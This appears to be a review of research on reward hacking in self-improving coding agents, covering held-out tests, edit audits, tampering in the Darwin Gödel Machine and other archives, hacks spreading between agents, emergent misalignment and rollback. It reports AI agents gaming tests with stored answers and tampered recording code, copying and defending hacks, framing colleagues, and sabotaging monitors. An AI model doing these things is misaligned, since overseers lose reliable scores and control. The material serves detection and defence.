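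Across three commercial coding agents, 14 solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. On inspection, seven were hacks, such as stored answers, and three relied on shortcuts that could not solve the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, so treating every failure as cheating would have wrongly flagged them. Each of these four failed only one held-out test. Flagging only solutions that failed two or more would have cleared them, but it might also have missed some of the hacks.

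The held-out tests also missed three shortcut solutions that Claude Code submitted. The solutions passed every test, visible and held-out, because the contest's test cases were too similar to one another. In other runs, Claude Code hard-coded some answers and still failed the visible tests, so checking only successful programs would not have revealed the hard-coding.

GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the problems with clear instructions, it wrongly flagged one honest solution and missed no known hack. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed hacks among 308 submissions, too few to rank the better judges. The researchers also reviewed by hand mainly the submissions that at least one method had flagged, so the count could have left out hacks that every method missed.

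This result seems to conflict with *SpecBench*, where held-out tests revealed failures that the visible scores had hidden, but the two studies used different kinds of held-out tests. EvilGenie's were a random sample of the original test cases, so they missed the same problems as the visible ones. Such a sample catches stored answers but not a shortcut that works on all the original cases. SpecBench's held-out tests check different behaviour from the visible tests, so they can expose a weakness shared by all the visible tests.

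The programs also differ in size. A contest solution is short enough for a model to read in full and compare with the problem. SpecBench's reference solutions average 19,500 lines, and each of the disconnected database features would look reasonable to a reader. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on larger programs with more complicated goals. They note that ImpossibleBench found judges much less reliable on SWE-bench than on contest problems.

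Finally, a judge can flag code that looks like cheating, while held-out tests measure how much of the score on visible tests carries over to unseen ones. Someone who wants to know whether a self-improving agent has improved needs the held-out tests, and may also want a judge to find out what went wrong. Neither study compares the two methods on large programs, so it remains unclear how much a good judge would add there.

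### What the Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests show

The Darwin Gödel Machine's headline scores come largely from the tasks that guided its search. The clearest example is Polyglot, where the first agent scored 14.0% and the best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 search tasks. On the full benchmark of 225 tasks, which includes those 50, they scored 14.2% and 30.7%. If each agent did equally well on the 50 search tasks both times, the first agent solved 25 of the other 175 tasks (14.3%) and the best agent solved 50 (28.6%), so the score doubled on tasks that had played no part in the search.

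The agent gained 14 points on unseen tasks and 24 on the search tasks, so about 60% of the improvement carried over. The rest is not necessarily reward hacking, since the agent that scores highest on 50 search tasks is likely to have been somewhat lucky.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents in settings further from the original search. Some tests changed the benchmark and others changed the model:

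| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

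The first row is the best evidence of a real gain. The agent evolved on SWE-bench, without any Polyglot tasks, yet it did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved on Polyglot itself. Neither answers stored from SWE-bench nor a habit that helps only with Django could have produced this result. If each task is an independent draw, the 14.7-point gain is nearly four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck.

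The result in the other direction is much weaker. A gain of 4.5 points on SWE-bench is about nine tasks out of 200, roughly equal to its standard error. Zhang and colleagues call the gains across benchmarks consistent and take them as evidence of general skill, but only one of the two is large enough to support that claim.

The results with other models are also mixed. The agent evolved on SWE-bench kept a large advantage on o3-mini and gained a larger one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These tests used SWE-bench again, including tasks from the search, so they show that the edits helped other models but not that they work on new tasks. The agent evolved on Polyglot lost almost all of its advantage when Claude replaced o3-mini. Its gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points correspond to about three tasks each. Zhang and colleagues interpret even these gains as evidence that the improvements generalise across models,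 which is too generous.

The Polyglot agent's changes probably compensated for difficulties that o3-mini had with the original tools. Claude did much better from the start, so it would have needed less help. The changes would still be a real improvement for anyone who uses o3-mini. The 28.9% result may partly reflect the same effect, since that test also used o3-mini. Running the SWE-bench agent on Polyglot with Claude would show how much of the gain depends on the model.

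Another experiment selected agents using only Polyglot's Python tasks, then tested the resulting agent on other programming languages. It performed about as well on them as an agent selected on all the languages, and much better than the initial agent. This is more evidence against narrow specialisation, although all the tasks came from one benchmark.

Neither benchmark checks whether the code is secure or readable. Both are public, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models have probably seen SWE-bench during training, which could inflate the scores of both the first agent and the evolved one.

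The evolved SWE-bench agent also makes several attempts at a task and picks the best, which uses more computing power than a single attempt. A user may be happy to pay for that, but the first agent might have narrowed the gap in scores with several attempts too. A fair test would give both agents the same computing budget for each task.

The transfer tests also cover only the top-scoring agents, not other branches of the archive or separate runs such as the one that produced node 114.

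Measured gains can depend on the choice of benchmark. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, built on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that lets an agent learn from comparisons as well as from single failures. The agent can compare its own attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. On Polyglot, the score rose from 50.8% to 93.3% with the same underlying model. On two benchmarks that had not guided the search, the gains were smaller, at 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on SWE-bench Multilingual. In the same comparison, the agent code that the Huxley-Gödel Machine produced lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro.

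These gains on new work are still substantial, but smaller than the 42.5 points gained on Polyglot. The gains are not directly comparable because the benchmarks differ in difficulty.

### How well other projects check their gains

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined how researchers support claims of this kind. In October 2026 they searched a preprint server for papers containing the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 114 that reported building and testing an improving system. Of these, 90 described the system as recursively self-improving. The review covers many kinds of system besides coding agents.

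| Check | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Some testing beyond the development tasks | 90% |
| Testing on tasks that played no part in selection | 60% |
| At least two complete runs with independent testing | 22% |
| Development and independent scores for the same rounds | 11% |

The last row is the most relevant to reward hacking, because only studies that report both scores during a run can show when the scores start to diverge. The 60% figure is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and in a random sample that a person classified independently, the figure was 45%. When the person and the assistant disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases.

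In 24 of the 114 studies, the researchers' own experiments showed gains that carried over only partly or not at all. One project on evolving agent code tried a version without its main safeguards. This version scored the highest of all on the development tasks, at 92.8, but averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar tasks, within a point of the agent it started from. In a robotics project, the system accepted changes for 123 rounds because each passed its tests, but the robot never completed the target task. The evaluator counted a reach as successful if the arm came within a certain distance, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance.

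The number of accepted changes is weak evidence of progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a system testing 99 useless changes would accept about four by luck if it kept every change that set a new record score and the errors in its scores were independent. AIDE² accepted seven out of 99, so its results on outside benchmarks are much better evidence of progress than the number of rewrites it accepted.

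Testing on new tasks is not enough to confirm a gain if the same kind of judge grades the answers. In one experiment that the review describes, the share of a model's answers that its own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. An independent check needs a grader with different weaknesses, such as tests that run the code or experts who have not seen the earlier scores.

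Chen, Zhu and Zheng also classified 20 well-known systems outside their main count, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. They record its headline result, a rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, as a score on the tasks that guided the search, with only partial separation between development and testing. Zhang and colleagues call their transfer results, which include 28.9% on Polyglot, "truly held-out tests". Both descriptions are fair, because only the SWE-bench result includes tasks used in the search.

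Even a perfect held-out test of the final agent would not show whether the agent has become better at improving itself. To test this, researchers have to give an early version and a late version the same starting program and the same budget, and see which produces the better successor. Of the 26 studies in the review that claim a better improver, only four made this comparison. In one of them, the original improver raised a system's score by 4.9 points, and the updated one raised the same system's score by 7.2.

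The Darwin Gödel Machine's closest equivalent is a run in which the first agent made every edit. That run ended 11 points below the full system on SWE-bench, which suggests that letting the editor change helped over the whole run. But the two runs soon had different agents to edit, so the full system may have done better partly because its editors had better agents to start from.

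## Auditing the code changes and removing what was inherited

Held-out tests can show that a score is too high, but not which edit raised it. Someone has to review the agent's code changes to find that edit. Removing it can be harder, because later versions may have inherited it and other agents may have copied it.

### Tracing a hack through the archive

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records each agent's parent and the edit that separates them. An operator who suspects an agent can trace its lineage back to the first agent and read each edit.

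If a test can detect the hack, a binary search is a faster way to find the edit that introduced it. Suppose the suspect agent is 16 edits away from a clean first agent. Testing the version halfway along the lineage shows which half of the edits introduced the hack, and repeating this step narrows the search to a single edit after four tests. This works only if the hack stayed in the code once it was introduced.

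The operator can then discard all the descendants, which is simple but loses any real improvements they made, or remove the bad edit from each one and test it again. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of about $350 for 60 tasks, re-scoring ten descendants would cost about $3,500, or a sixth of the price of the whole run. Some descendants would probably break, because later edits may rely on the removed code. In a system such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent partly by its descendants' results, the operator also needs to correct the ancestors' ratings.

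Archives can also have gaps. The system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* discards broken agents, so its archive would not contain an edit that tampered with the scoring and also broke the agent. Operators should keep rejected edits in a separate log, because an auditor could learn from them what the models tend to try. They also need to record each agent's parent. Wang, Zhang and Shao could not trace inheritance in ADAS, a system that designs agents automatically, because its published files lacked the information to link parents and children.

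A person can read every edit in a run of 80 iterations, and Sakana AI credits this kind of review with catching node 114. Manual review becomes impractical with thousands of edits, so researchers have started to use language models as auditors.

### Where an edit acts and what it breaks

Wang, Zhang and Shao's audit, published in September 2026, is the most thorough so far. It classifies each suspicious edit in two ways. One is the part of the agent code in which the edit acts, such as the code that carries out actions, records them or evaluates results. The other is the obligation that the edit breaks. The examples in this table are illustrations, not cases from the paper:

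| Obligation | An edit that might break it |
|---|---|
| Procedural integrity | The agent skips a check but carries on as if it had passed |
| Provenance | A result no longer shows which test or tool produced it |
| Representational fidelity | The log describes a failed command as a success |
| Completeness | The summary leaves out the tasks that crashed |
| Authorization | The agent uses a file or tool that it had no permission to use |

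These categories cover much more than false scores. An agent that shortens its error messages to save space may violate completeness without raising its score. The categories also overlap. Auditors might disagree about whether Node 114's edit to recording code made the record incomplete or misleading.

### Measuring the auditors with planted edits

Nobody knows how many edits in a real run are tampering, so real runs alone can't be used to measure how many an auditor misses. Wang, Zhang and Shao therefore inserted pairs of edits, one tampering and one harmless, into code changes recorded from real runs. Because they had written these edits themselves, they knew which ones were tampering. The auditor received the whole code change and the earlier versions of the affected files.

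In the easier of two tasks, the researchers pointed to particular lines and asked whether they were tampering. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 90.4% correct. In the harder task, which is closer to a real review, the auditor had to find the tampering lines itself. The researchers scored it on two measures:

recall = planted tampering edits found / planted tampering edits

false-alarm rate = planted harmless edits flagged / planted harmless edits

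Among the general-purpose models, recall ranged from 24.8% to 86.7%. All the auditors were worse at naming the role and the obligation than at spotting that something was wrong.

How useful such an auditor is depends on how common tampering is. Suppose that 5 edits in 100 are tampering. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap model with a recall of 74.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.3%, would on average produce

5 × 0.749 ≈ 4 true findings and 95 × 0.063 ≈ 6 false ones

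Most of its findings would be wrong, even though it rarely flags a harmless edit, because there are 19 times as many harmless edits to flag. If half of the edits were tampering, it would produce about 37 true findings and 3 false ones. The table applies the same calculation for 5 edits in 100 to two other auditors:

| Auditor | Recall | False-alarm rate | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
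| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for this task | 83.4% | 81.2% | 4.2 | 77.1 |

The small Qwen model has nearly the same recall as Sol, but only because it flags almost everything. Sol finds more than Luna, but a larger share of Sol's findings are false, and Luna costs about 3% as much.

An operator could let Luna screen every edit and ask Sol, or a person, to check the edits it flags. If the two models made independent mistakes, Sol would confirm about three of Luna's four true findings and fewer than one of its six false ones. Their mistakes probably overlap because they belong to the same model family, so the real benefit would be smaller. A second check also can't catch the tampering edits that Luna missed.

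It is best not to show the auditor the agent's score. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) asked models to accept or reject submitted programs. The models blocked most hacks, but most models let more through when they could see that a program had passed its tests. The strictest models also rejected some genuine solutions.

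### What the audit found in real runs

Wang, Zhang and Shao then had Luna audit the published records of four self-improving systems. They added ScientistOne to the audit, an automated research system that changes its working files but not its own agent code.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings carried by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Not traceable |
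| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

The last column is an average over runs. The audit covered only the main runs from each original paper, so it probably did not include the side experiment that produced node 114.

It would be a mistake to read these figures as the share of edits that were reward hacks. Luna's false-alarm rate applies to a single harmless edit, and one iteration can contain many. If an iteration made 15 separate harmless changes and Luna judged each independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

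1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁵ ≈ 62%

This is almost exactly the Darwin Gödel Machine's rate, so a high rate could arise without any tampering. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The planted harmless edits were counterparts of tampering edits, so they may have looked more suspicious than ordinary code, and many iterations probably make fewer than 15 changes. The researchers also checked a sample of Luna's findings on real edits by hand and give the details in a supplement. The error rate in that sample matters more than the error rate for planted edits.

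The breadth of the categories is another reason for caution. In HyperAgents, 59% of the findings concerned evaluation code. Its agents could not edit the official evaluator in the main experiments, so these findings presumably concern the checks that agents run on their own work. Weakening such a check is a fault, but it does not directly change the official score. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the largest group of findings, at 30%, concerned recording. Changes to recording code range from trivial ones, such as shortening a log, to damaging ones, such as node 114's edit.

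Finally, Luna judged the edits by reading them, which cannot show how much any of them raised a score. To confirm a hack, an operator would have to remove the edit and retest the agent. If the benchmark score fell while the held-out score stayed the same, the edit had been inflating the benchmark score.

The audit casts doubt on Sakana AI's statement that its review found only changes aimed at coding ability. Even if most of the 166 findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine are false alarms or minor faults, some are probably real problems. Sakana AI's reviewers may have been looking for something narrower, such as malicious code.

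### Do the best agents collect more tampering?

In both HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, bad edits from the first ten iterations were still present in the final best agents after 80 to 100 iterations, so neither system reliably removes them. An operator who audits only recent changes would miss these early edits.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agents carried about 3.5 findings, but this does not show that selection favoured the tampering. Harmless code and false alarms also survive from early iterations. At 1.18 findings per iteration, a lineage of only three edits would collect about as many even if tampering had no effect on the score. To show that selection played a part, the researchers would need to compare the best agents with others that had equally long lineages but lower scores.

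AFlow's low numbers are also hard to interpret. Its runs lasted 20 iterations or fewer, so findings had less time to build up. The paper also describes the system as more constrained. If that is why the numbers are low, restricting what an agent may edit would be a good defence.

### Why a known failure can stay in use

An agent can keep running with a fault after the fault has been detected. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using a security fault instead of a reward hack. Their agents had to check that they had permission before each protected action. A language model repeatedly edited the agents to make them cheaper to run, and one common edit made them reuse an earlier permission instead of checking again.

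Relying on a stored copy of the permission passed every test at first. The researchers then added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission without changing the agent's stored copy. The original agent still worked because it checked the permission every time, but many of the revised agents kept acting after it was withdrawn.

In one experiment, the search used the Darwin Gödel Machine's own functions for choosing parents and updating the archive. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting the same unsafe program until the run ended at iteration 100. Each of those archives contained a correct program, but the unsafe one ranked higher because its score came from the old tests. When the researchers updated the scores, the system switched to a correct program before anyone had written new code.

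A separate set of 72 runs shows which programs need rechecking:

| Programs that the system rechecked under the new rule | Unsafe at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Only the program it would edit next | 22 |
| Only the program it would run | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

Rechecking only the starting point for the next edit made no difference, because the system could still pick an unsafe program to run. The zeros apply only to the tests that the system used, and two programs from the third group still failed on new combinations of events.

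Rejecting bad edits was not enough, because the current program could also be unsafe. Many systems keep the current program when every proposed replacement fails. In 14 cases where the current program and both proposals had failed, this rule left an unsafe program running. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14.

Repairs also succeeded more often when models edited the original code instead of the failed code. Of 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of editing the failed code, compared with only one after six rounds of editing the original. Most of the difference came from one weaker model. A failed program may mislead a model that is trying to repair it, but stronger models often repaired it anyway.

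In these experiments, the original program was correct and the new tests were trustworthy. Someone dealing with reward hacking may lack both advantages. When an agent has hacked its evaluator, the tests are unreliable, and running them again will only reproduce the false score. With node 114, for instance, the operator would have to repair the detector before re-scoring anything.

Clean tests alone may not remove what an agent has already learned. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an attack in which poisoned benchmark tasks cause later versions of a self-improving agent to write insecure code on ordinary tasks. The attack worked on three systems, including a modified Darwin Gödel Machine, and the effect often persisted after the agents evolved further on clean benchmarks.

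### Hacks that pass between agents

An agent can pick up reward hacks from shared code, logs or plans, even if it does not descend from an agent that used them.

Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small models that cheated on programming tasks. They then showed some of the cheating programs to other models, presented as examples of a teammate's work on different tasks. They counted a new program as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak tests and failed a stricter set.

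After seeing ten examples from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 84.9% of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%. The rate was 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5's first attempt failed and it received the error messages, it cheated in about a quarter of cases. A second small model used a different exploit, which spread much less. Hu and colleagues suggest that the first exploit looked like ordinary testing code, while the second looked unrelated to the task.

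In a chain where each agent saw only the previous agent's work, some models kept cheating long after the agent that started it was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the hacked programs also gained more comments defending the hack, and the comments became more persuasive. On hard tasks, the hack spread further with each step.

A simple formula explains why hard tasks make this worse. Suppose that each agent sees k programs that passed the tests, and that a small share x of them are hacks. The chance that the agent sees one is about k × x. Let θ be the chance that it then cheats, and u the chance that it passes the tests when it sees no hacks. The share of hacks among the next set of passing programs is then about R × x, where

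R = k × θ / u

The hack spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is about 0.6 when agents pass 80% of tasks and about 1.7 when they pass 30%. Honest solutions dilute the hacks, so a hack spreads most easily where honest solutions are rare. Honest solutions could also become rare late in a self-improvement run, once most of the easy improvements are gone.

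Plans can also lead other models to hack. When one of the cheating models wrote a plan and another model wrote the code, nearly every coding model produced some hacks, compared with almost none when the plan came from an honest model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one model similarly writes the request for each edit and another carries it out, so an auditor should read the requests as well as the code.

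### Does it help to mark a hack as rejected?

In a Harvard Business School preprint, Vaid tests how agents behave when the shared record labels a hack as wrong. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by breaking the rules. When the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with nearly all of those that saw an accepted cheat.

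Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. But the record still showed the next agent how to cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat there cheated themselves, even though it was nearly always marked as rejected.

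The obvious remedy is to delete the cheat from the record. Vaid did not test whether this would stop the spread, but one result suggests that it might help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record, a difference small enough that it could be chance. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the shared memory contained the hacked programs themselves, and several models copied from it. Passing on a short summary may therefore be safer than passing on the code.

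The results also depend heavily on the model. Most of Vaid's experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An operator cannot assume that the next model will behave the same way, since Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied hacks more readily than almost any other model.

### When the loop also trains the model

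If the model stays frozen, everything an agent has learned is in its code and files, where someone can find and delete it. Some newer systems also retrain the model, and a person can't read a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) line by line.

The concern comes mainly from Anthropic. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained models in Anthropic's own coding environments and found that those that learned to reward hack also misbehaved on unrelated tests, as *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) explains. Rogero lists deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research among the results. Further training on human feedback removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a model could wrongly appear to be fixed.

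Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow fault produces much broader ones. Later studies have also found it, but not in every case. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with four open models and found that reward hacking was easy to produce, but the broader misbehaviour was inconsistent. A small model that was among the most affected framed a colleague for misconduct in 65% of its runs on one test, but its average across all the tests was 12.8%. The largest model hardly changed in the version of the experiment where its prompt described the hacks.

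Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, saw a clearer effect in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. It also did not rise in a control version of the training environment with the weaknesses fixed, which suggests that the hacking caused the rise, rather than training in general.

They also tested two ways to prevent it. The first, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked, but its other behaviour stayed close to that of models that had never hacked. MacDiarmid and colleagues had also found that this worked, but Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models. The second was to train the model beforehand on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with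 good behaviour. The model seemed to accept the idea when questioned, but after learning to hack it behaved worse than a model without that training.

Inoculation prompting may keep a self-improving agent's model from misbehaving elsewhere, but it leaves the hack and the false score in place.

Repairing the environment does not undo the changes that training has already made to the model's weights. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were communicating again soon after the first repairs, and Rogero notes that training had continued in the meantime. Training may have left the agents with a habit of looking for exploits, or the repairs may just have been incomplete.

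### What a rollback has to cover

A rollback returns a system to an earlier state. For a self-improving agent, restoring the old code is only part of the job:

| Part of the system | What can remain after a simple restore | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The bad edit in other branches of the archive | Remove it from every descendant or discard them |
| Scores | False or outdated results that still guide selection | Repair the evaluator, then test again |
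| Memory and prompts | Notes, plans or instructions that contain the hack | Restore copies from before the hack |
| Logs | Examples that later agents can copy | Move them where only auditors can read them |
| Weights | Habits that training has reinforced | Return to a version saved before the hack earned reward |

The operator should stop the run before changing anything, because a running agent can copy the hack into a new version or a shared file. The operator then has to fix the evaluator before correcting the scores, for the reason node 114 illustrates. The operator should also keep the logs, because investigators need them to find out when the hack began and what else it affected.

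Operators have to judge how far back to go. The first agent is usually the safest choice, but returning to it gives up everything the run achieved. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a compromise in which the system returned to an earlier version that passed the current tests, and paused if there was none. All of these runs ended with correct programs that still cost over 40% less to operate than the original, excluding the cost of the tests. If the weights were retrained, an operator can return only to versions that somebody saved. Saving one before each round of training takes few resources compared with repeating the run.

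The agent must not be able to edit the rollback procedure or the saved copies. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that a system able to revise its own auditing or rollback could gradually make human oversight ineffective. They also cite an earlier survey that found little evidence about whether repairs last across later versions.

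Operators can gather some of that evidence themselves with a drill before a long run. They plant a harmless but recognisable edit in an early version, let the system build on it, and then try to remove it. If the edit still turns up in a descendant, a stored prompt or a shared log, a real hack could have survived there too.
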